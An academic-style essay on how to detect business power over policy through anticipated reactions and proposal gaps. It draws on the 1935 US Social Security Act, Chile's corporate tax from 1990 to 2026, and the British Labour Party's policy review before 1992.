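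Before 1929, escaping interstate competition was not enough to bring about federal social insurance. Congress could have created it in the 1920s without worrying that factories would move from Ohio to Georgia, but it did not. Republicans with close ties to business were in power for most of the period, and the Supreme Court tightly restricted federal interference in employment. Money was not always the obstacle, since pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War had taken 37% of federal spending at their peak, but tariffs that northern industry wanted had paid for them.

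The contrast between 1929 and 1935 supports Hacker and Pierson more strongly. State governments, like Washington, faced hardship and public demand, yet they did very little. Wisconsin had its scheme running in July 1934, after legislators had tailored it to employers' most serious objections. As neighbouring states considered costlier plans, Wisconsin employers were relieved that theirs was so lenient. One alternative explanation for the states' inaction is that they were broke, as state and local tax revenue fell from $6.8 billion in 1930 to $5.7 billion in 1932. That would explain inaction on pensions better than on unemployment insurance, which a state could make employers finance.

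The federal design for unemployment insurance addressed competition between states. Congress taxed payrolls nationwide but let employers deduct most of the tax if they paid into an approved state fund. A state with a fund therefore no longer put its firms at much of a disadvantage, and by mid-1937 every state had passed a law. This suggests that fear of competition from other states had held legislatures back, but it is not a clean test, because employers in a state without a fund would have paid the tax anyway while the state's unemployed got nothing.

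Judges are a less convincing alternative explanation than they first appear. The Supreme Court drew the same line between the two kinds of law as employers did, upholding a limit on women's hours in 1908 and striking down a minimum wage for women in 1923. But the Constitution was the same in industrial and farming states, so it can't explain why so few industrial states had tried a minimum wage. Trade unions might explain it, since Theda Skocpol, the leading critic of explanations based on business power, found that American Federation of Labor unions in industrial states usually opposed these laws alongside employers.

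Party control and public opinion are much harder to set aside. Roosevelt's officials wanted things that their Republican predecessors had not, so the difference between policy in 1929 and policy in 1935 partly reflects a change in sincere preferences and can't measure what fear had been holding back. Officials may also have had something new to fear. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Barbara Brents argued in *Capitalists and Social Security* (1991) that economic crisis, protest and unstable elections convinced political leaders that a political crisis was coming, and divided capitalists over what to do. If so, some officials may have come to fear the unemployed more than employers, even if their fear of employers had not lessened.

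Hacker and Pierson give weight to fragmented institutions, business power, the Depression and the later effects of the Act itself. They also suggest that the Depression weakened employers directly, since a threat to stop investing means less when investment has already collapsed. They concede that it also made politicians keener on growth, which would strengthen employers. The argument from the level of government is firmer because it predicts an effect in only one direction.

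### Employers begin to anticipate

Once federal legislation was likely, employers had to guess what politicians and voters would tolerate. Almost all of them had opposed social insurance before 1935, but now a few expressed support, and others said they agreed with the principle and then attacked the details. But Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on the advisory council for the legislation, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it.

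In October 1934 NAM chairman Robert Lund told a private meeting of employers that members of a government business council were inclined "to support something which they themselves don't believe in". They privately thought unemployment insurance unsound but wanted to make it bearable, which means only their strategic preference had moved, not their sincere one. Lund wanted open opposition, so he may have exaggerated how reluctant the compromisers were. Still, he asked his audience not to repeat his remarks, and Folsom himself argued that employers had to accept legislation as inevitable.

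Groups of employers then tried to change three parts of the bill. They wanted contributions from employees as well as employers, an exemption from old-age insurance for firms with their own pensions, and a form of unemployment insurance that might have allowed more federal control. They lost on all three, although the Senate had at first accepted the exemption. As Hacker and Pierson acknowledge, these defeats prove little by the logic of the diagram. The stronger evidence is that Congress was choosing among versions of a law that nearly all employers would have kept off the agenda if they could.

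Southern employers did better. Southern Democrats held powerful positions in Congress and wanted to protect a low-wage labour market that depended on Black workers. The final Act left out agricultural and domestic workers, which excluded three-fifths of Black Americans, and set no national minimum for aid to the elderly poor. The drafters had already chosen a decentralised system of unemployment insurance partly because they expected Congress to insist on one.

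Treasury officials in Washington still worried that the proposals would alarm business, which helped persuade the administration to phase in payroll taxes over three years. Hacker and Pierson found no sign that such worries had a larger effect, though officials may have ruled out a bolder plan at the start without leaving a record.

### Approval after the fact

Employers' hostility faded quickly. In a 1939 survey by *Fortune* magazine, 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, 24.3% wanted to keep it as it was, and a clear majority wanted changes. By 1950 there was little organised opposition to extending it. Companies had learned to subtract expected federal benefits from the pensions they promised their workers, so a rise in federal benefits could save them money. An observer in 1950 who looked at who benefited from the Act might well have concluded that large employers had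 been behind it.

Hacker and Pierson warn against treating employers' later approval of a law as evidence of who had influence when Congress voted, because the law itself can produce that approval. Employers may stop fighting a law because they can't repeal it. They may get officials to soften it in practice, reorganise around it, or sincerely change their minds. Firms that the law hurts may also close, leaving a business community that likes it better.

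In a 1997 article, the political scientist Peter Swenson argued that New Dealers designed the Act so that important employers would support it afterwards. Firms that already paid for benefits stood to gain when a payroll tax raised the costs of competitors that did not. This is also a theory of anticipated reactions, but here officials adjust to support they expect rather than to capital flight they fear. Showing that few employers lobbied for the Act therefore doesn't refute the theory, which depends on what the reformers expected.

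The evidence on that question is rather thin. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, wrote that violent opposition from either employers or labour would probably mean trouble later, but in the same statement he thought unemployment insurance could probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not". He also recalled that the drafting committee paid little attention to how old-age insurance would affect private pensions. Outside the railroads, such pensions probably covered no more than 5% of the civilian workforce, so few firms had a cost advantage to gain.

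Hacker and Pierson ask Swenson for more direct evidence of officials' thinking than they themselves can offer for many states in the 1920s. Their request is somewhat justified, because the drafters of the Social Security Act left detailed accounts of their work. If employers' future approval had been as central as Swenson believed, those accounts ought to mention it more often.

Swenson had made a related claim, that firms with generous benefits favoured social insurance during depressions because their own benefits had become a competitive burden. The historian Sanford Jacoby had already disputed this in *Reckoning with Welfare Capitalism* (1999), arguing that ideology often stopped American employers from seeing any such interest. Folsom dropped his opposition only in 1933, mainly because he thought the programmes were inevitable, and then spent most of the next fifteen years trying to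 keep them small. The sociologist G. William Domhoff uses newer archival sources to argue that the business leaders who supported the Act were not minor figures. If he is right, a minority of employers had more influence over the Act's contents, but this would not show that the majority had wanted it.

Swenson restated his case in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), which starts from the puzzle of why Democrats who depended on capitalists for money passed landmark social insurance without a labour movement like Scandinavia's. Hacker and Pierson responded the same year, adding "capitalist power" to Swenson's "capitalist interests" in their title. Interests and power are distinct, since employers can benefit from a law they had no power to obtain or tolerate one they had the power to stop. Paster, in *Bringing Power Back In*, finds that since the 1990s researchers have learned a lot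 about what employers want but have neglected their power.

Swenson (2004), in *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, answered with the example of Henry Axel Bueck, who ran Germany's most powerful industrialists' association. Bueck supported national social insurance from the beginning and praised it extravagantly about twenty years after Germany created it. Employers' later approval is therefore not always a sign that they have adapted to defeat. But the example is persuasive because Bueck's earlier support is on record, whereas most American employers were on record as opponents in 1935.

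Swenson's view of employers came from Sweden. In *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* (2019), he recalls being surprised that powerful Swedish employers had stood contentedly aside while the labour movement introduced its reforms. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, objected that employers had often been antagonists when welfare states expanded. An employer who says nothing about a bill may be content with it or may have given up hope of stopping it, and only evidence from before the bill became unstoppable can show which.

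## Chile's corporate tax, 1990 to 2014: tracing options that were considered and dropped

A finance minister who never proposes a higher tax is as hard to interpret as an employer who says nothing about a bill. In *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America*, the political scientist Tasha Fairfield (2010) asked such ministers what they had wanted. She studied 82 tax proposals that governments in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia made in 48 reform packages between 1990 and 2008. She also looked for reforms that officials had thought important but decided not to propose.

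The Concertación, a centre-left coalition, held Chile's presidency from the end of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in 1990 until 2010. Some of its leaders thought companies paid far too little tax, but after an early increase to 15%, the coalition raised the corporate rate only once more, to 17%.

### Finding proposals that nobody made

Fairfield conducted 381 interviews with 322 people, mostly between 2005 and 2007. She spoke to nearly all the finance ministers from the years she covered, to tax officials, legislators and business leaders, and to Ricardo Lagos and Carlos Mesa, who had been presidents of Chile and Bolivia respectively.

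Interviews mattered especially in Chile, where only the president can introduce tax legislation. Legislators can approve or reject the articles of a tax bill but can't amend them. A deputy who wanted to double the corporate tax therefore couldn't put that on record by introducing a bill, and the finance ministry avoided announcing reforms it expected to fail. To identify the dropped reforms, Fairfield had to ask current and former senior executive officials.

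She compared her interviewees' accounts with one another and with records of committee meetings and floor debates, business associations' written analyses, and newspapers from the time. In Chile she also obtained some reports that officials had written for internal use. The newspapers helped where people had since changed their positions. Many interviewees had trouble recalling reforms from the early 1990s, and the written records could not always fill the gaps, so she concentrated on later reforms.

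These checks work better for events than for motives. A transcript can confirm that a senator opposed a tax, but not that a minister privately wanted a higher one. If officials discussed an option in private and dropped it, the only evidence may be what they said afterwards.

### The bargain of 1990

In the years Fairfield studied, Chile's corporate tax worked as an advance payment on the owners' personal income tax. When a company paid a dividend, the owner owed tax at the personal rate, less what the company had already paid. Companies kept about 65% of their profits, which were taxed only at the corporate rate. Owners could also spend profits without formally taking them out, for example by registering the family car as company property. The low corporate rate therefore allowed rich people to avoid much of the personal tax. Fairfield calculated that in 2003 the top 1% paid an average of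 12% on their income and profits, about half what the top 1% of Americans paid in federal income tax. Taxing them at the American rate would have raised another 2% of GDP.

When the Concertación took office in 1990, the corporate rate was 10% and applied only to profits that companies paid out. The new government wanted 20% on all profits. Its proposal gave a range of 15% to 20%, which showed business that the government would accept less than 20%, and the final rate was 15%. The government also agreed to raise value-added tax (VAT) by two points, to let the corporate increase expire in 1994, and to propose almost no other tax increases during its term. These concessions cut the expected revenue from 3% of GDP to 2%.

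Business leaders accepted the deal partly because they thought some social spending would make Pinochet's market economy more legitimate. Manuel Feliú, who led the main employers' confederation, called it "a low price to pay for economic and social stability." The political scientist Kurt Weyland treated the reform as evidence that a well-organised business community makes redistribution easier. Fairfield disagrees, because employers resisted nearly every later increase and their organisation helped them do so. The reform also mostly reversed Pinochet's late tax cuts. Total tax revenue fell from 18.1% of GDP in 1987 to 14.4% in 1990, then recovered to only 16.9% in 1992.

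Officials had reason to worry about investment in 1990, because business had supported Pinochet and distrusted his successors. But private investment surged after the corporate tax rose, which gave officials some evidence that companies could tolerate a higher rate. In 1993 the government made the 15% rate permanent in exchange for lower top rates of personal tax and another promise not to raise direct taxes, this time for four years.

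### One visible point

Lagos, a socialist, became president in 2000 and wanted more money for social programmes. His finance minister, Nicolás Eyzaguirre, told Fairfield that "the big money is in direct taxes", meaning taxes on income and profits. But the bill the government sent to Congress that year mainly targeted evasion of indirect taxes such as VAT. It had discussed making it harder for professionals to avoid income tax by turning their earnings into company profits, but decided it lacked the political capital.

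Even the milder bill took almost a year to pass. The head of the tax agency recalled that he didn't know whether to negotiate with the opposition's senators or with business leaders, who sometimes attended the same meetings and said the same things. Chile was also in a recession, and Eyzaguirre worried that higher direct taxes might make it worse, so politics was not the only reason for caution in 2000.

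After that fight, the government had no plans to raise the corporate tax in 2001. The idea came from the Christian Democrats, a coalition party, and in particular from Senator Alejandro Foxley, a former finance minister. Foxley suggested raising the corporate rate from 15% to 18% and cutting the top personal rate from 45% to 35%. Business and the right liked the cut but disliked the increase. After negotiations, the corporate rate went to 17% and the top personal rate to 40%.

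| | Corporate tax rate |
|---|---|
| In force before the reform | 15% |
| Finance minister's ideal, as Fairfield infers it | 20% to 30% |
| Opening proposal | 18% |
| Bill sent to Congress, and law | 17% |

The visible bargaining moved the rate by 1 point, from 18% to 17%. The proposal gap, the difference between the minister's ideal rate and the 18% proposed, was at least 2 points (20 minus 18) and at most 12 (30 minus 18). The law therefore fell 3 to 13 points short of the minister's ideal, and 67% to 92% of that shortfall arose before anyone made a proposal. On Hacker and Pierson's line of policies, nearly all the bargaining took place in employers' half.

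Comparing the bill with the law does not reveal even the single point, because Foxley conceded it before the bill entered Congress. A reader could find that concession in newspaper coverage of the negotiations, but the larger gap appears only in the interviews.

The upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower end. Eyzaguirre said the rate should be far higher, and Fairfield presumed he meant somewhere between 20%, the coalition's goal in 1990, and the Latin American average of about 30%. He also told her the corporate rate ought to equal the top personal rate, which would put his ideal at 40% or more. But he wanted to raise the tax gradually, so he might have asked for little more than 18% in 2001 even without any opposition. Fairfield answers that the bill could have scheduled increases over several years.

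The gap also depends on whose proposal we count. The 18% figure was Foxley's. Left to itself, the government would have kept the rate at 15%. Measured from that rate, the gap is 5 to 15 points.

Fairfield thinks the Senate would have rejected a larger increase. The Unión Demócrata Independiente (UDI), the more hardline of the two main right-wing parties, moved to strike the corporate increase from the bill and lost by 26 votes to 12. Four of the 26 were from the other right-wing party, Renovación Nacional, and said they would have preferred a one-point increase. If all four had switched sides, the increase would still have survived by 22 to 16. Her conclusion therefore depends on what the senators who abstained or were absent would have done, and the government may have been somewhat too pessimistic.

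### VAT in 2003 and a private discussion in 2005

In 2003 the government needed money for health and anti-poverty programmes and to replace revenue from tariffs, which it was cutting under trade agreements with the United States and Europe. Many in the coalition wanted to tax companies or high incomes. Lagos recalled telling them that this was impossible because the right would reject it in the Senate. He raised VAT instead, over his own side's objections.

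The constraint left a public trace in this case, but a misleading one, because someone who saw only the bill might conclude that a centre-left government preferred to tax consumption. The coalition's complaints suggest that it didn't, and Lagos's account connects the choice of VAT to the expected defeat of the alternatives.

An opportunity came in the election year of 2005, when Joaquín Lavín, the UDI's presidential candidate, accused the coalition of failing to reduce inequality. The government responded with a bill to abolish a tax break for wealthy shareholders. The right had defended it for fifteen years but felt it had to vote for the bill. Senior officials also privately discussed raising the corporate tax. Eyzaguirre remembered being "tempted to send that bill" and believed it would have embarrassed the right just before the election.

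The government never sent the proposal to Congress. One finance ministry official told Fairfield that the government had considered how many conflicts it was already in and decided against another. It had recently fought mining companies over a tax on copper, and the shareholders' bill had annoyed business too. Fairfield suspects that officials also wanted to leave the next president, Michelle Bachelet, on good terms with employers. Some in the coalition thought it unwise to discuss taxes at all during a campaign, so fear of voters may have contributed.

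There was no bill, so there was no vote or public argument about one. The only accounts of the discussion come from people who took part in it or worked nearby, some of whom spoke to Fairfield that same year.

### Losing a vote and losing investment

In most of these episodes, officials feared a long, damaging fight that they would probably lose. Fairfield therefore attributes the low tax mainly to instrumental power, which she traces to three sources. Business had close ties to the right-wing parties, which could often block bills in a Senate that still included unelected members. Employers in different industries were unusually united. And governments consulted business associations on economic policy so regularly that a quarrel over tax could disrupt cooperation on other matters.

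Structural power was much weaker. Eyzaguirre dismissed business's warnings about investment as "nonsense", and some business figures admitted to Fairfield that a 20% rate would have made no difference to the economy. Foreign investors had little reason to care about the corporate rate, because they paid a 35% tax when they took profits out of Chile and could deduct the corporate tax from it. A higher corporate rate therefore affected the timing of their tax payments more than the total amount.

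Some of what Fairfield counts as instrumental power began as a response to structural power. The coalition started consulting business closely in 1990 because it feared that investors would lose confidence. By 2005 that fear had faded, but the habit of consultation remained and gave officials a reason to avoid conflict.

Fairfield points out in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* that Argentina's governments, by contrast, raised the corporate tax from 20% to 35% in the years after 1991, although capital could leave easily. Argentine business was divided and had no strong right-wing party to defend it. But the same governments failed to end an expensive income tax exemption for interest earnings, which mostly benefited people with high incomes.

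Argentina's tax exemption for interest outlasted the economic crisis of 2001. After the crisis, the tax agency gained access to bank records, which had been politically impossible in the 1990s, but interest stayed untaxed. In her dissertation, Fairfield attributes this to investors' structural power and to the smaller revenue the tax could now raise. Savers can move a deposit abroad far more quickly than a manufacturer can move a plant, so officials in the same country could reasonably fear taxing interest but not taxing profits. A single score of business power in Argentina would hide that difference.

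### Weighing what a minister says

Fairfield's main method is *process tracing*, which means testing explanations of a single decision against detailed evidence of how officials reached it. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four kinds of test. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive. If fear of business kept a corporate tax bill from Congress in 2005, somebody in the government must have considered raising the tax. Passing this test proves little, since officials may have considered the idea and disliked it. *Smoking-gun* evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence barely weakens the explanation. An example would be a memorandum advising the president to drop the bill because employers would retaliate. *Straw-in-the-wind* evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less likely, and a *doubly decisive* test confirms one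 explanation and eliminates its rivals.

Interviews rarely fit these categories neatly. Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman proposed a more flexible approach in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), where they asked how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. That number is the *likelihood ratio*, and it tells the researcher how far to revise the odds:

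odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Fairfield asked Mario Marcel, the budget director under Lagos, how much weight officials gave to the argument that taxes discourage investment. He said they didn't give it much, and explained that the coalition had never had enough votes to raise taxes without the opposition. Let H₁ be the explanation that officials held back because they expected to lose in Congress, and H₂ the explanation that they held back because they feared higher taxes would discourage investment.

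A reader persuaded by Lindblom might start out thinking H₂ three times as likely as H₁. The odds for H₁ are then 1 to 3, or a probability of 25% if these are the only two explanations. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Marcel would answer as he did if H₁ is true and a 15% chance if H₂ is true. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the initial odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 3, which raises the probability of H₁ to 57%, a large change that should still leave the reader quite unsure.

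In hindsight, a centre-left budget director might rather blame the opposition's votes than admit that investors' threats had worried him, so he might well give the same answer if H₂ were true. If the chance of that is 40% rather than 15%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of H₁ rises to only 33%. His answer would still be some evidence for H₁ unless he were equally likely to give it under either explanation.

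More witnesses help if their accounts are independent. If Eyzaguirre's similar account also had a ratio of 4, the two together would multiply the odds by 16 and bring H₁ to 84%. But the two men worked together for years and may have settled on a shared version of events. If Eyzaguirre would have agreed with Marcel whatever the truth, his testimony adds nothing and the probability stays at 57%. Fairfield and Charman therefore judge each new piece of evidence in light of what the researcher already knows. Readers still have to choose the probabilities themselves, and two careful readers may choose different ones, but they can see where they disagree.

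A third, more awkward explanation is that Lagos and his ministers may never have wanted the tax very much and claimed otherwise to please their supporters. Fairfield argues that former officials had little reason to mislead a foreign academic, but this is only mildly reassuring, because they knew she would publish and presumably cared about their reputations.

Her interviews with other ministers from the same coalition are better evidence. Eduardo Aninat, finance minister in the 1990s, told her in 2007 that he had considered the corporate rate adequate. Andrés Velasco, who became Bachelet's finance minister in 2006, had said in 2005 that the rate was "more or less where it should be". He thought a low corporate rate encouraged companies to reinvest their profits. Centre-left economists evidently felt free to admit that they didn't want a higher tax, which makes it somewhat more believable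 that Eyzaguirre did want one.

Velasco's case also shows how little we can learn from the tax rate alone. The rate was 17% under both Eyzaguirre and Velasco, but Eyzaguirre had a proposal gap of several points and Velasco had almost none. This is true whether or not years of avoiding the fight had made Velasco's view easier to hold.

### What the students changed

The next increase came from a conservative president, Sebastián Piñera. After an earthquake in February 2010, he proposed raising the corporate tax to 20% for a year and then gradually returning it to 17%. Piñera was a billionaire under attack for conflicts of interest, and Fairfield thinks he wanted to show that he would not govern for big business. He also needed votes from the Concertación, which then had a majority in the Senate. In 2012 Congress permanently set the tax at 20%, the rate the Concertación had wanted in 1990.

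From 2011, students protested on a large scale, demanding better public education and drawing attention to inequality. Bachelet returned to the presidency in 2014 and introduced a sweeping tax reform to pay for changes in education. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, argues that the protests broke business's implicit veto over tax policy. Politicians now had to consider how angry voters might react, as well as employers.

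The bill would have raised the corporate rate to 25% and made owners pay personal tax each year on all their companies' profits, including profits left in the business. The second change would have ended a central feature of the old system, which let owners put off personal tax on profits until they withdrew them. In July 2014 the government agreed with senators from both sides to make this change optional. Companies could pay 25% and have their owners taxed each year, or pay 27% and let their owners keep putting off personal tax. Owners who waited would get credit for only 65% of the corporate tax.

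The government got a higher rate than it had asked for, since many companies would pay 27% and the bill had proposed 25%. But business kept the right to defer personal tax, which was worth a great deal to owners who reinvested their profits. The proposal gap worked well for a single number in 2001, but it would be misleading in 2014 because the important concession concerned which profits owners had to pay tax on.

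Fairfield attributes the concessions largely to structural power, which means the cause had changed since 2001. Business warned of lower investment and higher unemployment, and few people were demonstrating for the bill while Congress debated it. She quotes a student leader who complained that employers would themselves cause the slowdown they predicted. The complaint describes the problem well, but a minister's account would be better evidence of whether officials believed the warnings.

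Congress simplified the system in 2020 and kept the 27% rate for large companies. In 2023 the lower house rejected a broader tax reform by President Gabriel Boric. His successor, the conservative José Antonio Kast, took office in March 2026 with the economy shrinking and unemployment rising to 9.4%. Batschke (2026) reports in *Chile's Congress puts President Kast's economic overhaul on track to becoming law* that Kast's main economic law will gradually cut the rate for large companies from 27% to 23%. According to La Prensa Austral's *Reconstrucción* (2026), the Senate approved the cut by 26 votes to 24, and the rate will reach 23% in the 2029 business year. By the same margin, senators voted to restore full credit for the corporate tax, undoing part of the 2014 compromise.

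The tax cut is poor evidence of constraint, since Kast openly favoured lower taxes. But the same law may constrain his successors, because it offers large investment projects up to 20 years of guaranteed tax stability, a written limit on raising their taxes. El Pingüino's *Gobierno promulgará este viernes la Ley de Reconstrucción* (2026) notes that this provision survived review by the Constitutional Court.

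### Options that never came up

An interviewer can recover a dropped option only if someone once considered it. Eyzaguirre's ideal rate is on record because he had thought about it and was willing to talk. If officials learn the limits so well that they stop imagining anything outside them, their stated ideals will be close to current policy, and the proposal gap will look small where constraint is strongest.

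In 2001 nobody in the negotiations asked for a rate above 18%, but in 2014 Congress adopted rates of 25% and 27%. The higher rates may have been possible all along, or the protests may have made them possible. We can't tell which from the 2014 law, but it does suggest that the range discussed in 2001 was narrower than what a Chilean government could sometimes achieve.

A researcher can also take a list of policies from other countries and ask interviewees about each one by name. Argentina, for example, had a modest national wealth tax and gave its tax agency almost unrestricted access to bank records. A former Chilean minister might remember a conversation about either policy that he would never have mentioned unprompted. If he says he never thought of a wealth tax, he may have seen no use for one, or he may have worked so long among people who thought it hopeless that nobody brought it up.

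## The British Labour Party, 1987 to 1992: telling fear of investors from a change of mind

Bachrach and Baratz showed that obedience alone is not evidence of power. In their example, a soldier halts when an armed sentry orders him to. He may fear the gun, or he may believe in obeying sentries, and an observer would see him halt in either case.

In their example, two more men approach the sentry. One rushes the gate and the sentry kills him, which Bachrach and Baratz count as force rather than power, because the threat failed to make him comply. The other wants to die and disobeys so that the sentry will shoot. They think this man had power over the sentry, who fired because he feared punishment for neglecting his duty. We need to know what people wanted before we can say who had power over whom. Bachrach and Baratz argued that this does not require mind-reading, because courts infer intent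 from behaviour and researchers can do the same if they observe a situation in enough detail. They also admitted that the person complying may not know his own reasons. A young man who obeys his rich uncle may be unable to say honestly whether he admires wealth or wants the inheritance.

The British Labour Party presents the same problem on a larger scale. It lost its third election in a row in 1987, reviewed its policies, and went into the April 1992 election with a much milder economic programme. Its leaders may have feared investors, wanted votes, or come to believe the old policies were wrong.

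### What Labour dropped and what it kept

Seven groups carried out the policy review, and Labour published their main report in 1989. Labour softened some of the results again before 1992. The 1987 and 1992 manifestos give a rough idea of how far the party moved.

| | 1987 manifesto | 1992 manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| British savings invested abroad | Use the tax system to bring them home | No such scheme |
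| Privatised telephone and gas companies | Return both to "social ownership" | No promise to take back either |
| The pound | No commitment to a fixed rate | Keep it in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism |
| Tax on high incomes | Reverse the cuts that the richest 5% had received | Raise the top rate from 40% to 50% |

Labour's decision to drop its scheme for savings abroad is the change most likely to have come from fear of investors. The scheme would have removed tax privileges from pension funds and insurers that kept too much money overseas. Few voters can have cared about it, but fund managers had good reason to. The motives for the other changes are less clear. Millions of people had bought shares in British Telecom and British Gas, so promising to renationalise the companies risked losing votes as well as investors' confidence. The exchange rate commitment reassured currency traders,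 but some Labour leaders also thought it was the best available way to control inflation.

Labour's election promise of a 50% top rate of tax on high incomes suggests that fear of the rich did not wholly govern its policy. A party that cared only about votes might have dropped the promise too, since the Conservatives made tax the centre of their campaign. Labour probably kept the policy because its leaders believed in it.

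The published papers of Labour's policy review can't show whether the party feared investors or had changed its mind. Labour wrote them for voters and investors to read, so they record only its strategic preferences.

### Wickham-Jones and Hay

Two British political scientists, Mark Wickham-Jones and Colin Hay, argued about Labour's motives in the journal *Politics and Society*. In *Capitalist Models and Social Democracy*, Coates (2010) reviews their exchange and their later work, and criticises both.

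In 1995 Wickham-Jones explained the change by what he called a modified theory of structural dependence. The original theory, like Lindblom's, holds that politicians depend on owners of capital because voters do. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein formalized it in 1988. In their model, a well-designed tax on profits need not reduce investment once it is in force, but firms invest less while they are expecting it. An opposition party can therefore frighten investors years before it has the power to legislate.

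Wickham-Jones argued that Labour's leaders understood this and moderated the programme to "satisfy the fears of markets". He also thought the leaders feared losing voters who were afraid of how business would react to a Labour government. The electoral motive is therefore hard to separate from the fear of investors. A poll that found voters doubtful about Labour's economic competence could be evidence of either.

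In Wickham-Jones's account, only some of Labour's policy changes came from fear of investors. He thought that after the defeat of 1983 Neil Kinnock, the new leader, had tried to move the party towards the European mainstream. Labour wanted a state investment bank, better industrial training, a stronger industry department and barriers to hostile takeovers, in the hope of building something like West German capitalism. That looks like a change of conviction. The theory of dependence has to explain the party's later retreat from these plans.

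Hay replied in 1997, accepting much of the description, and later wrote that Labour "sought assiduously to anticipate and appease fears" among industrialists and financiers. But he denied that Labour had to do so. He thought some capital would probably leave under a more interventionist government, but not enough to defeat its programme. He called Labour's approach "preference accommodation", meaning that it took what business and voters wanted as fixed. He wanted "preference shaping", in which the party would persuade manufacturers that public investment served their long-term interests. He blamed Labour's failure to try this on a lack of courage and imagination, and on think tanks that deferred to what they took to be the interests of finance.

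Wickham-Jones and Hay both describe Labour leaders who adjusted to the reaction they expected from investors. They disagree mainly about whether the expectation was correct. Wickham-Jones thinks Labour saw accurately that its policy space was narrow, while Hay thinks the space was wider than Labour believed, which makes the case one of misanticipated reactions. Wickham-Jones replied that his own article described what Labour did, while Hay's was a "normative counterfactual". This is fair to Hay's article, but Wickham-Jones needs a counterfactual too, since he has to suppose that Labour would have kept more of its programme if markets had been calm.

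The timing supports Wickham-Jones's argument less than one might expect. In a 1999 book, Hay argued that Labour moderated mainly to win votes until 1992, and mainly to appease business only afterwards. Watson and Hay (2003), in *The Discourse of Globalisation and the Logic of No Alternative*, credit Wickham-Jones with showing that from 1992 Labour courted British industry first, then the City, and finally overseas investors. Each group could move its money more easily than the one before, which is consistent with a fear of disinvestment. But Watson and Hay point out that behaving as if the theory were true does not confirm it. Labour could have overestimated the power of the people it courted.

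Opinion polls do not settle the question either. Labour led by about twenty points in the spring of 1990, but *Major and the Labour Party*, an account on the journalist Paul Anderson's website, describes the two main parties as neck and neck from spring 1991 until the election. A close race makes each vote more valuable. It also gives investors more reason to worry about a Labour government than they would have if Labour were certain to lose. So the motives to win votes and to reassure investors should have strengthened together.

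Later economic evidence somewhat favours Hay. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, writing on an LSE blog, find some sign in long-run British data that investors' power limits workers' gains in the short run, but the division of income between wages and profits varied much more than structural dependence implies. These findings help in judging how much policy choice Labour had, but they don't show how much its leaders believed it had in 1990.

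Coates is unconvinced by either man. He objects that Hay never explains why Labour adopted free-market ideas just as, on Hay's own account, their limits were becoming clear. British business had long preferred such ideas, and large British firms were unusually inclined to invest abroad, so Labour had some reason for its fears. Earlier Labour governments had also met resistance from business and given way. Coates writes that New Labour, as the party called itself under Tony Blair, "got its surrender in early", before it took office.

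Ganderson (2022), in *Prawn cocktails and cold shoulders*, finds that the Conservatives defied the City of London over banking reform after the financial crisis and over Brexit, while Labour kept trying to accommodate it. Ganderson attributes Labour's caution to its sensitivity to disinvestment combined with weak political ties to finance. Both parties faced the same City, so its economic weight can't by itself explain why they treated it differently.

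### Looking for a difference between fear and conviction

Someone who acts from fear should speak differently in private. In 1934, for example, some American employers publicly accepted unemployment insurance that they privately thought unsound. Labour politicians may sometimes have done the opposite and pretended in public to be afraid. Watson and Hay argue that Blair and Gordon Brown, in speeches between 1995 and 1997, presented globalisation as an outside constraint to make choices they already favoured look unavoidable. If so, a private remark that the party "had no choice" deserves more weight when the speaker had nobody to placate.

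Researchers can also check whether a policy returns when the threat weakens. Labour won a majority of 179 seats in 1997 and still kept to the spending ceilings it had inherited from the Conservatives. Fear of losing that election can no longer have been the reason, although Labour had promised beforehand to keep the ceilings and breaking that promise would have damaged the party. Fear of investors and sincere caution both remain possible explanations. The new government also imposed a one-off tax on the privatised utilities, whose pipes and cables could not leave the country. This fits a fear of capital flight rather well, but the tax's popularity could also explain it.

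A better test came in 2009, when several of Britain's largest banks depended on the state to survive. Labour announced a top income tax rate of 50%, the rate it had promised in 1992 and later abandoned. The new rate applied only to income above £150,000, a much higher threshold than in the 1992 plan, and the government faced a huge deficit and an angry public. Still, the return of the same rate after seventeen years suggests that some people in the party had continued to want it.

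Officials who don't have to face a reaction might choose differently from those who do. For Labour, one could compare the economic spokesmen with backbenchers in safe seats. But the backbenchers may already have held more radical views, which may be why no leader promoted them. Following the same politicians before and after they took on an economic post would be more informative. If a politician's private opinions did not change while his proposals became milder, fear of investors is a more likely explanation than a change of mind.

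An experiment could avoid the problem of comparing different people. A researcher would give a randomly chosen half of a group of politicians a credible forecast that investors will stay whatever the tax rate, and then ask everyone to choose a rate. If the politicians given the forecast chose higher rates, the difference would be an estimate of the proposal gap caused by fear of investors. If the two halves chose the same rate, either fear was not affecting their choices or the politicians didn't believe the forecast, so the researcher would also have to ask them what they now expected investors to do.

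### What officials believe about investors

Bauerle Danzman and Slaski (2021), in *Explaining deference*, studied these expectations among staff at investment promotion agencies, the public bodies that try to attract foreign firms. They showed each person eight pairs of policy packages and asked which package in each pair was more likely to entice investment. The packages varied randomly and independently in five features, including tax holidays, help with permits and distance from a deep-water port, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

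Tax incentives mattered most, accounting for 38.5% of the variation that the researchers could attribute to the five features. Yet the firm surveys that Bauerle Danzman and Slaski cite suggest that investors care much less about these incentives. In a World Bank survey in 12 developing countries, 58% to 98% of the firms that had received incentives, depending on the country, said they would have invested anyway.

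Beliefs also differed with where respondents worked. In agencies with a politically appointed head, adding a five-year tax holiday raised the chance that staff would choose a package by 11 percentage points, and a ten-year holiday raised it by nearly 20. In other agencies, staff showed no clear preference for tax holidays. Bauerle Danzman and Slaski suggest that political appointees need quick deals that the government can announce. If they are right, political pressure makes officials more likely to believe that investors demand tax breaks.

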